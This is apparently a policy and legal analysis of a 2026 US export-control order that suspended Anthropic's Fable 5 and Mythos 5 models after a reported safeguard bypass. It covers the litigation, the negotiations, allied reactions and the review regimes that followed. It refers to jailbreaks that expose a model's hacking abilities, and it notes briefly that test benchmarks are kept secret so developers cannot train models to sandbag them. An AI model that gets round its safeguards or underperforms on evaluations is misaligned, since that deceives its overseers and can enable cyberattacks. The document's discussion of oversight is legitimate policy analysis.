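The exception doesn't fit naturally even for Fable 5, because Anthropic sold access to a service on its own terms and never gave the public a copy of the model. But the government's position is awkward too. If letting people send prompts counts as releasing the model to them, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people before the letter arrived, which sounds a lot like publication. If it doesn't, the access is hard to call an export.

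The exception can also have perverse results, because a company that posts its weights online for anyone to download has a much better claim to it than one that keeps them private and adds safeguards.

According to Harvard Law Review, the exception for published software and the protection for informational materials both build First Amendment values into the rules by letting people exchange information freely. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, argued in its complaint that Fable and its answers are informational materials. That argument should have had some force against § 4817, which incorporates the protection. It would have been harder to use against § 744.22, which has no such clause, so Legion would have had to rely on the Constitution itself or one of its other objections.

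It's uncertain how a court would apply speech protections to a model's answers. An essay written for a user looks like ordinary information. A working exploit does too, in part, but it can also be used to break into a computer. According to Hoefer, the 1990s encryption disputes settled that the government can control exports of intangible code. Something therefore isn't exempt from export law just because it consists of text or numbers. An order that cuts off all of a model's answers, including ones about history and politics, raises a more serious speech problem than one limited to exploits.

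Anthropic could have made a different First Amendment claim, that the government was punishing it for its views. In August, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had done that when it blacklisted the company (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), but her ruling concerned a different department and statute. In the Washington litigation, a divided appeals panel allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its supply chain, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. To win on the export order, Anthropic would have needed evidence of why Lutnick and the White House acted, and there is little public evidence that they acted out of revenge.

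### Kessler's testimony on procedure

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order hadn't needed an interagency review, as S&P Global reported.

Kessler's testimony looks right as a description of § 744.22, because the text lets BIS act alone, but it is a poor defence of the order under § 4817. Under that section, several departments identify the technology, and the secretary is supposed to work with the Defense and State departments when he sets the level of control. Kessler was talking about the letter, so an earlier identification may have existed that he didn't mention. If there wasn't one, his testimony helps the case against Lutnick's first authority.

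He also said that the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models". This statement doesn't show that CAISI had assessed the bypass before June 12, or that anyone had compared the risk from Chinese or Russian military intelligence with the risk from, for example, Canadian programmers.

Several members criticized the method. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

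Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next AI company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June 2 executive order. That path is formally voluntary, but by Kessler's account BIS may use export law against companies that decline to follow it. A company that believes BIS has no power over remote access might reasonably want a court to confirm that before it has to decide whether to follow the path.

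Getting a court to say so would be difficult. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), federal agencies normally have to take public comment on new rules, and people can sue over arbitrary decisions. In 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), Congress exempted ECRA from most of the APA, including its sections on judicial review. So issuing the letter without public comment didn't in itself violate the APA, although the separate comment requirement in § 4817 still applies.

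Courts can usually still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Claims of the second kind are hard to win because a judge generally has to find a clear violation of the statute, and showing that the official's reading was the weaker of two may not be enough. The government could therefore have won a case over the June 12 order even if most export lawyers thought its view of remote access was wrong.

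### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, was the first to sue over the order. It filed on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that some of the company's developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Anthropic wasn't a party. When asked about the case, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working with it to resolve the matter.

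Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to throw out the order and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement while the case continued.

To get that injunction, Legion would have had to show harm that a later ruling couldn't repair. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" in its complaint, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and argued that a company could never recover the ground it lost while a leading model was offline. This slightly overstates the harm, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Claude Opus 4.8 was still available. But suddenly losing a tool central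 to its development work was a real injury.

Legion's Canadian staff made it a useful test case. The letter applied to them directly, so the government couldn't say that Legion had lost access only because Anthropic chose to shut everyone out. They were also outside the United States, so the deemed-export rule wasn't the main issue. The court would have had to decide whether a model on an American server is exported to Canada when someone there uses it. Under the 2014 opinion, the answer should have been no, unless the government could show that the model's output was itself controlled technology.

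The court did not rule on this question. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, a week after Legion filed, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a July 31 notice from Legion's own law firm, discusses the dismissal and quotes Diana Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers. She said the case had always been about more than Legion, and concerned whether an agency can turn off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

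A case becomes moot when there is nothing left for the court to fix. Legion withdrew its case, so no judge had to decide whether it was moot. If the case had continued, the government would have had a strong argument that it was, because Legion wanted the court to cancel an order that no longer existed.

Legion could have replied that a defendant can't always end a lawsuit by stopping the disputed conduct, since it might resume that conduct once the case is dismissed. Kessler's remark about the tools at his disposal would have supported that argument. Courts also make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties but always end too soon for a ruling, and an order that lasted 18 days could plausibly qualify. But Legion would have needed to show a reasonable expectation that Commerce would cut off its access again, and by July Anthropic and the administration were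 getting on much better.

Plaintiffs who drop a case this early can usually file it again. Legion, or any other customer with foreign staff, could probably bring the same claims against a future order. The government could still cite the June 12 letter as an example of its power, because no judge has ruled it unlawful.

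## How Anthropic responded between June 12 and June 26

Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, but said publicly that it was wrong and sent engineers to Washington to get it lifted. The public criticism didn't last long. On June 12 the company wrote that the government had not followed a fair or transparent process, but a week later, in a statement to Axios (2026), it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership".

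### The June 12 statement

In a statement that Friday, Anthropic announced the shutdown, apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding. It based its argument on the position it took at launch, that a developer can't prevent every bypass but can make serious ones difficult and catch the attackers who find them. Anthropic calls this defence in depth. As part of this approach, it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and block attacks, a policy it says has real downsides with those customers.

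Anthropic argued that, with these layers in place, Fable 5 was about as risky as models already on sale. The company said a narrow bypass should be expected and managed, and didn't justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

That conclusion is right if the standard requires a recall for any bypass. Anthropic knew before launch that outside testers had found limited bypasses, so it could never have released Fable 5 under such a rule. But the administration said its rule covered only models at or above the level of Mythos. Most developers could have carried on under that rule, at least in June, so "all" was an exaggeration, though it would have become less of one as other companies caught up.

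The claim about comparable risk is the weaker part of the argument because it holds only if the safeguards work, which was in dispute. Anthropic was probably right that this particular bypass exposed nothing new, but on Friday the officials were relying mainly on the company's word. They also had contrary advice from the NSA. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026), the White House had asked the agency to help review the finding, and it replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away.

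### Whether Anthropic should have paused

David Sacks replied that Anthropic had always put safety first until it had a consumer product to protect. This time it had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", he said in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

This is a fair criticism. Anthropic had said in April that a Mythos-class model was too dangerous for general release. It had also recently called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* noted. That record makes it hard for the company to call a pause of a few days unreasonable. Anthropic had also filed to go public, which gave outsiders a reason to discount its opinion that the flaw was minor.

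In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down, said that the reason was nonsense, and argued afterwards. He thinks Amazon's finding was worthless, but that refusing was bad politics. He also wants AI companies to set a precedent of withdrawing a model when the government asks, because a later request may be a good one. He would make an exception if the calls had made it clear that officials knew there was no jailbreak and might never let the model return.

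Press accounts summarised by Herrera and Nolan say that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, and many AI security experts say there is no known way to build them. If Anthropic had agreed to an open-ended pause until it had such guardrails, Fable 5 could have stayed offline indefinitely by the company's own decision, with no government order to challenge.

Anthropic was right that the bypass didn't justify a recall, but it probably should have offered a short pause with a fixed end, such as three days of joint testing with CAISI. None of the published accounts mentions such an offer from either side. A pause might not have satisfied Lutnick, but it would have answered Sacks' criticism and caused little disruption, since the model had been out for only three days.

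### Amodei's essay on blocking dangerous models

Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government regulate advanced AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers would have to put their models through testing and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

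Anthropic released a legislative framework with the essay and a summary of the framework under the essay's title, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

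Some of this resembles what Commerce did on June 12, and some of it doesn't:

| What Amodei and Anthropic proposed | What happened on June 12 |
| --- | --- |
| The power covers four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that worsens the other three | The concern was cyberattacks |
| The government can reverse a release as well as block one | The order took two released models offline |
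| The government decides in light of an assessment by a qualified third party | Amazon reported a bypass and the NSA helped to review it, but nobody published an assessment |
| A new law gives the government authority it doesn't yet have | Commerce used existing export law |
| The law protects companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions | The letter described no specific flaw and set no test for lifting the controls |

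Anthropic could support a power in principle and still object to how an official used it. It had also set out its conditions before the order was issued. When it wrote on June 12 that the government should act through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", it was repeating the essay's position.

But the essay complicates Anthropic's position in two ways. The FAA can ground an aircraft in an emergency before finishing its investigation, and a regulator modelled on it would presumably want the same power over AI models. Amodei doesn't discuss how much evidence an emergency order would need. He also wants someone other than the developer to judge the risk. On Friday's calls, Anthropic judged its own safeguards and asked the government to accept the result, which its own proposal wouldn't have allowed.

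Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) points out that the US government had shown it could stop a frontier model but had not settled who should make that decision or what evidence should be enough. Amodei had tried to answer both questions in his proposal, and they soon came up in the talks.

### No sign of a licence application or a lawsuit

In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence, but no one has publicly reported whether it did. BIS would probably have rejected an application, given its presumption of denial.

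There is no report of Anthropic suing over the order, and whether its executives considered doing so has not been reported. The only known suit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech. Anthropic was willing to sue this administration in general, since it was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would probably win if a judge considered the merits, but that getting a judge to do so would be hard. He also expected a suit to make a political settlement much less likely, and thought the White House might take it as a declaration of war. These concerns could plausibly explain Anthropic's restraint, although the company hasn't given its reasons. Anthropic was also already talking to the people who could lift the order.

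### The talks from June 12 to June 18

According to *Anthropic meet White House officials to dispute ban* (Sunil, 2026), Anthropic's technical staff met virtually with officials starting on Friday, June 12. Amodei spent the weekend on the phone trying to get the decision reversed, without success. By Sunday, June 14, senior engineers were in Washington. Sacks wrote on X that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved", and that it was up to Anthropic to act next.

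The main meeting took place at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Anthropic's team included Logan Graham, who heads the group that attacks the company's own models to find dangers, and Nicholas Carlini, who was lead author on its assessment of Mythos Preview. The team met staff from the national cyber director's office and researchers from CAISI, led by its head, Chris Fall. Lutnick dialled in from the G7 summit in Évian, France. The Treasury did not take part in person, according to a Politico report that thezvi quotes.

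Anthropic's engineers presented the model's cybersecurity safeguards and repeated that the government's concerns were overblown. The officials still believed that users could get past the guardrails to Mythos's hacking abilities. WIRED reported that Commerce was willing to let Fable 5 return to consumers, probably on condition that Anthropic fully resolved the jailbreak concerns. The talks had ended by Tuesday, June 16, with the controls still in place. Herrera and Nolan describe an impasse.

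A day of technical explanation wasn't enough because the two sides hadn't agreed on which bypasses were tolerable. Anthropic could show that its safeguards stopped most attacks, but it had already admitted that they wouldn't stop all of them, so both sides could cite the same evidence.

On June 17, Amodei and Trump attended the same roundtable at the G7. Sam Altman, the head of rival OpenAI, sat beside Trump, while Amodei sat across the room next to French president Emmanuel Macron. Amodei reportedly urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" in how they regulate AI.

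Trump told Axios that he left the summit thinking Amodei was "nice" and "smart". Asked whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security, he replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He also said that Amodei had responded "very quickly" and "very responsibly", which seems to conflict with his own officials' complaint that the company had brushed them off. But he didn't rule out using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over private industry.

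On Thursday, June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on restoring access and on a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff* (2026), which summarises the report, lists some of the criteria under discussion: how far someone had got past the safeguards, what abilities this exposed, and what the real-world consequences would be.

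Anthropic also sent Lutnick a proposal. In it, the company promised to communicate better with the administration and deal with security risks faster, according to a source cited by GMT8 Press (2026). The source said the talks were going smoothly, but there was no timetable yet for the longer-term changes.

Under this outline, a severity scale would reflect Anthropic's main point, that some bypasses matter much less than others. The government would get a company that took its calls seriously and fixed problems quickly, which many officials had cared about at least as much as the flaw itself.

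The same day in Seoul, Chris Cauri, who runs Anthropic's international business, told reporters that the company was "very confident" the models would be back in the coming days. But it was eight days before some US organisations got Mythos 5 back, and twelve before the controls on Fable 5 ended.

### Tom Brown's role

WIRED reported on June 24 that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, had replaced Amodei in the talks and that they were going better as a result. A person involved in the calls told WIRED that Brown "is not being a weirdo like Dario and can actually engage" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *Anthropic's White House Negotiations Are Reportedly On Track*).

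A source told Axios that Amodei never stepped aside for someone else. The source said Brown became more involved because the talks had become more technical, and he could sit with government specialists and go line by line through how the models behave under stress.

The timing suggests that Brown became involved gradually rather than replacing Amodei in late June. Brown had several conversations with Lutnick and Cairncross on the first weekend, and by Monday, June 15, he was already leading the discussions with Sarah Heck, Anthropic's policy chief. Amodei was still making calls that weekend and was at the G7 on Wednesday. Brown probably took over most of the daily negotiating early on, while Amodei stayed involved.

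The personal explanation also suited the officials who gave it, because blaming Amodei's manner avoided the question of whether the order had been a good idea. Fortune (2026) reported that anonymous officials repeatedly described him as arrogant and unavailable, an account Anthropic disputed. The view that Brown helped outlasted the dispute, and in September Axios called him "instrumental" in repairing the relationship.

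### The government rejects the first fixes

Friendlier talks didn't settle the technical question. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers had come to Washington to prove that the problem was already resolved and that they were only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the NSA said the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic had to make more.

This is some of the best evidence that the government's concern went beyond hurt feelings. Shortly after the June 15 meeting, Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic's technical staff would persuade the government's that the order was a mistake. But if the official is right, the specialists who looked at Anthropic's changes still wanted better ones. They were much better qualified to judge than the political appointees on the Friday calls.

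But the account comes from one unnamed official on the side that had to justify the order. The official didn't say when the agencies rejected the changes, what the changes were or which attacks still worked. Without those details, it's hard to tell whether the agencies had found a way to extract Mythos-level exploits, which would be a serious finding, or were still asking for guardrails that nobody could get past, a standard no fix could have met.

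On June 12 Anthropic had treated the finding as too minor to act on, but in Washington it was changing its safeguards to satisfy the government. It may still have considered the danger minor and made the change because blocking one more technique was a small concession for getting its best models back.

The talks involved far more agencies than one source expected for a single technical issue. The White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, joined the technical discussions, and agency heads were persuaded one at a time. Commerce let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was still unclear what the government had required of Anthropic. The company expected to keep negotiating over Fable 5 through the weekend.

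## How customers, Congress, allies and other developers were affected

Most of Anthropic's customers lost little when the two models went offline, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Claude Opus 4.8 still worked. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, judged the disruption minimal for that reason. SC Magazine UK called it widespread and gave the example of Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued. Key is probably right about the typical customer, but companies that had already built Fable 5 into their products had urgent work to do that weekend.

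Greenberg Traurig told such companies to disable or reroute anything that still called the two models. It also advised them to record when access ended and which substitute they used, in case a regulator or client asked.

The order also exposed a gap in many contracts. Cloud providers typically give customers a bill credit for a short outage, and customers may be able to cancel after a very long one. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the 18-day outage fell between the two. Contracts often excuse a provider when war, disaster or sometimes government action prevents it from delivering, but the firm thinks they also need to specify how quickly the provider must move customers to another model and whether the customers' own deadlines pause in the meantime. A software company that had promised a client work built on Fable 5 by June 20 could have owed the client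 damages while Anthropic owed the company nothing.

Nobody had to warn customers, since Commerce and Anthropic settled everything in letters to each other. The law firm Spencer Fane wants AI companies to promise prompt notice of any threatened export control. It also asks who should bear the cost when the government demands a stricter safeguard that blocks more legitimate requests, as happened to Fable 5's coding users after the dispute. The firm sells this kind of advice, so it has a reason to stress the gaps, but they look real.

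### What cyber defenders lost

The security professionals who signed the open letter against the order said it had taken the best models away from defenders. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also said this, and added that the controls did nothing to deter attackers, because many Chinese systems have fewer guardrails and would probably match Fable 5 within months.

The loss to defenders was real but fairly concentrated. Most had gained little from Fable 5 because its classifiers blocked so much security work. Members of Project Glasswing lost more because they had Mythos 5 without those classifiers. But they had used it for only three days, and Mythos Preview had already found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them. If the members kept Mythos Preview, which the letter did not clearly cover, two weeks without Mythos 5 probably did limited damage to their work. A longer shutdown would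 have been much worse, especially if attackers had got an equally strong model in the meantime.

### Britain

Downing Street spent the first days asking for an exemption. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported that officials were phoning contacts across the US administration with little result. The Telegraph then quoted a source who said there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Some later articles reported this one source's estimate as a formal American refusal. Britain had no access until the controls ended for everybody.

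TechSpot reported that the UK's AI Security Institute was among those that lost access, while it was still evaluating the systems. This is consistent with Anthropic's System Card, which describes the institute's team as still attacking Fable 5's safeguards at launch. If TechSpot is right, the order cut off one of the few outside teams that had already found a serious way past those safeguards, and that team could have helped to check a repair.

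TechSpot also presents a joint warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a response to the episode. The agencies said AI would transform cyberattacks within months. But they didn't name Anthropic, and American officials signed the warning too, so it is poor evidence that allies were protesting the order.

British politicians were blunter. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had lost the most advanced AI "by a decision taken in another country" and needed its own. In a statement quoted by Bracy, Al Carns, an MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Any hospital trial of Fable 5 was at most three days old, so Carns was mostly describing a future dependence. The government already had a £500 million fund for British AI developers, and the order made the case for spending it much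 stronger.

### The European Union and the G7

On Sunday, June 14, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission also saw the episode as another reason for Europe to rely less on foreign technology.

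Reports conflict on whether the EU had access to Anthropic's latest models before the order. A Financial Times report in The Irish Times says the Commission had recently gained access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June and that the EU lost it days later. But a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, written after the order, says the EU was still seeking access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes talks about access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but also lists ENISA among the organisations that lost it.

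ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. So in June the EU most likely had an offer, and Commission officials perhaps had some early access, but ENISA had not started testing.

At the G7 summit in Évian, several countries talked to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about the idea of "trusted partners" around the opening dinner on June 15, diplomats told Reuters. The partners could be countries or companies. Two days later French president Emmanuel Macron said it was good that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*. He said he had pleaded with the Americans not to keep the best AI to themselves, and warned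 that US companies would lose value if Washington could switch off their products abroad.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that the leaders didn't discuss the order itself and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Macron may have made his plea in general terms, or outside the main session. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* also reports no binding commitments. Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in his letter of June 26, but Chatham House noted that all the organisations he let back in were American.

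Allies' access remained uncertain after the controls ended. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the UK institute, although comparable US organisations did receive it. It was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and Anthropic did not explain why. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the institute had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart.

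Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The office of the national cyber director had asked both companies to keep the new models from British testers until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

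That statement is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release earlier in September, unless the Americans had finished testing it first. Politico described the request as being about the order of testing, and the institute did not lose access permanently. In December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

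### Questions from Congress

On June 18, four House members wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions. The Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo names them as Liccardo and Ted Lieu, both California Democrats, and Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida, both Republicans. They wanted answers by June 26 and offered to hear secret material in a classified session. The full letter, from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, covers these points:

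- which laws and rules Commerce relied on, and whether it had gone through the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology (questions 1 and 2)
- the facts behind the claimed risk of military intelligence use, the technical evaluations, and who took part in them (3 and 4)
- whether other public models, including ones anyone can download, had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested them all by the same standard (5)
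- when officials first raised concerns with Anthropic, whether they asked for a voluntary pause, and whether they gave the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem (6 and 7)
- what it would take to withdraw or revise the requirement or grant a licence, how long each would take, and who would decide (8 to 11)
- whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters, and whether a general control would go through public rulemaking (12)

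Full answers to the questions would settle much of the dispute. The fifth question rephrases Anthropic's main technical argument, and the seventh concerns the disputed claim that Amodei refused a reasonable request. The members did not take a side on either issue.

Commerce partly answered in July, when export control chief Jeffrey Kessler told a different House committee that the letter had not needed interagency review and that assessing models was CAISI's job. In the exchanges S&P Global reported, he gave no evaluation results or comparison with other companies' models.

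Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop in June that Congress should pass a law setting out how frontier models are tested and approved. He and fellow Democrats Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff repeated the call in an August 4 letter to six senior officials, asking for a reply within 30 days.

Some of their nine questions, in the text from Sen. Mark Warner's office, go further than the House letter. They asked how a company could rebut a finding or appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk. They also asked what legal power officials use when they informally tell a company to change a model and mention export controls as the alternative. That last question matters most for later models, because there is no order to challenge if a company gives in to an informal request.

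The senators worried most about China, arguing that customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available will turn to Chinese ones. They cited a Chinese AI lab under US trade restrictions whose share price roughly doubled after June 12. The timing suggests a link, but share prices move for many reasons. They also cited a company that OpenAI's models had broken into during a test in July. It had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because an American one kept refusing to help. That is a real problem, but it came from safeguards rather than export controls, and Anthropic had just made Fable 5's safeguards stricter to satisfy the government.

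### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI was the next developer affected. The national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Altman discussed it with Lutnick on June 24, and Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

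OpenAI agreed, and on June 26, the day Lutnick let some organisations back onto Mythos 5, it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that OpenAI called the limit temporary and said it did not want government-controlled access to become the norm. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, wrote that the White House had cleared the model by July 8 and that OpenAI planned a general release for the next day.

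GPT-5.6 reached the public about two weeks late, but OpenAI never had to withdraw a product that people were using. This was a better process than the one Anthropic went through, though OpenAI's customers still had to wait for approval from officials who had published no standard for granting it.

### Whether voluntary review had become licensing

President Trump's June 2 executive order expressly said that it created no licensing requirement. After the June 12 order, Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication Transformer, wrote that the administration had "effectively established a licensing regime" (quoted in Key). CEPA said the controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight, and Spencer Fane called the voluntary framework "coercive in practice".

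The administration says it intervenes only when a model is exceptionally dangerous. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because they had suddenly become more heavy-handed. According to Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

Whether the system amounts to licensing depends on whether developers of the covered models can refuse to take part, not on how few models it covers. They can formally refuse, but OpenAI was deciding how to respond two weeks after Commerce had threatened its main rival with criminal penalties. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew what tools BIS had if they didn't follow the voluntary path.

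Fear of a similar letter can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government since before the June 12 order. No developer is known to have refused a request, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. The companies also released models rapidly through September despite the reviews.

It's also doubtful that officials applied their rule only to models at Mythos's level. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, and the limited release covered all of them, including Luna, which OpenAI designed for speed and low cost. OpenAI may have launched the three together for convenience. But in September the official who spoke to Politico described a policy for "every new frontier model", which is broader than the rule officials gave in June. Even a threshold fixed at Mythos's level would cover more models each month as other developers caught up.

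Overall, Hashim's description fits Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. They needed the government's agreement to release their strongest models widely, and they had good reason to expect that going ahead without it would harm them. The system lacked the parts of licensing that protect applicants, such as published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Hashim noted that safety advocates had hoped for licensing, but he thought an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" was the wrong way to get it.

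### The August framework

The June 2 order had given agencies until August 1 to replace this ad hoc approach with a procedure. On August 3 the White House said the framework was complete but wouldn't describe its contents, The Next Web reported. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The government keeps the hacking benchmarks and the threshold for coverage secret.

Keeping the test questions secret makes some sense, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The reason for keeping the threshold secret is less clear. Unless the threshold is public, outsiders can't check whether officials review only Mythos-level models. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out when European officials may demand access to a model.

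Officials met industry representatives on August 4 to settle the details of the pre-release review. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) cites an Axios report that the process would apply only to closed models, whose developers keep control of the weights. Exempting open models fits badly with a rule based on danger, because nobody can recall a model of Mythos's strength or add safeguards to it once its developer has posted it for anyone to download. The case for checking such a model before release is therefore stronger than for Fable 5. The exemption makes more sense as policy towards China, because it spares American open models that compete with Chinese ones.

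The government also took more control over who gets early access. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported in August that officials now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. If the sources are right, the government gained the power over Anthropic's customer list that it had wanted since the quarrel over the Korean telecom company.

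None of this came from a new export regulation. The August framework is based on the June 2 order, and Commerce's power to send another letter like Lutnick's doesn't depend on the framework.

### Anthropic's bill

Anthropic meanwhile tried to get Congress to write different rules. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not have required the outside evaluators who test models to have a licence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that the company admitted was "not precise enough" and promised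 to rewrite.

The court requirement looks like a reaction to the June order. If it had been law then, Lutnick would have had to persuade a judge that Amazon's bypass put the country in imminent danger of catastrophe. He would have lost on the public evidence, though he might have had stronger evidence to show in private.

The October version also looks like a retreat from Amodei's proposal, two days before the order, to let the government block any advanced model that failed its tests. A model can fail a serious safety test without anyone being able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, and by the time someone can, it may be too late to block the release. Amodei's June version handles that case better. The October version protects a company much better from an official who acts on a weak report, but only if Congress also stops Commerce from using export law to get the same result without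 a judge.

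## The partial reversal of June 26 and the end of the controls

On the afternoon of Friday, June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter that let the company give Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported this that evening, and most other outlets followed on June 27. Fable 5 stayed under the licence requirement for four more days.

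### What the June 26 letter changed

Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, the co-founder who had done much of the negotiating, and not to Amodei. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes its main clause. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer Mythos 5 to:

- the entities named in an annex to the letter, Annex A
- those entities' foreign national employees
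- Anthropic's own foreign national employees

A bank on the list could now let its whole security team use Mythos 5 without checking who had a green card and who was on a work visa. But the clause mentions only employees, so a bank that used foreign contractors might still have had to stop them from using the model.

The June 12 letter had never required a licence for Americans using the model in the United States, so the main legal effect of the new letter was to let the organisations listed in the annex extend access to their foreign staff and overseas offices. Anthropic could in theory also have served unlisted American organisations if they limited use to Americans in the United States. But its spokesperson told Axios that it was restoring access for "the approved set of providers", so in practice the list of exemptions from export law determined who could have the model.

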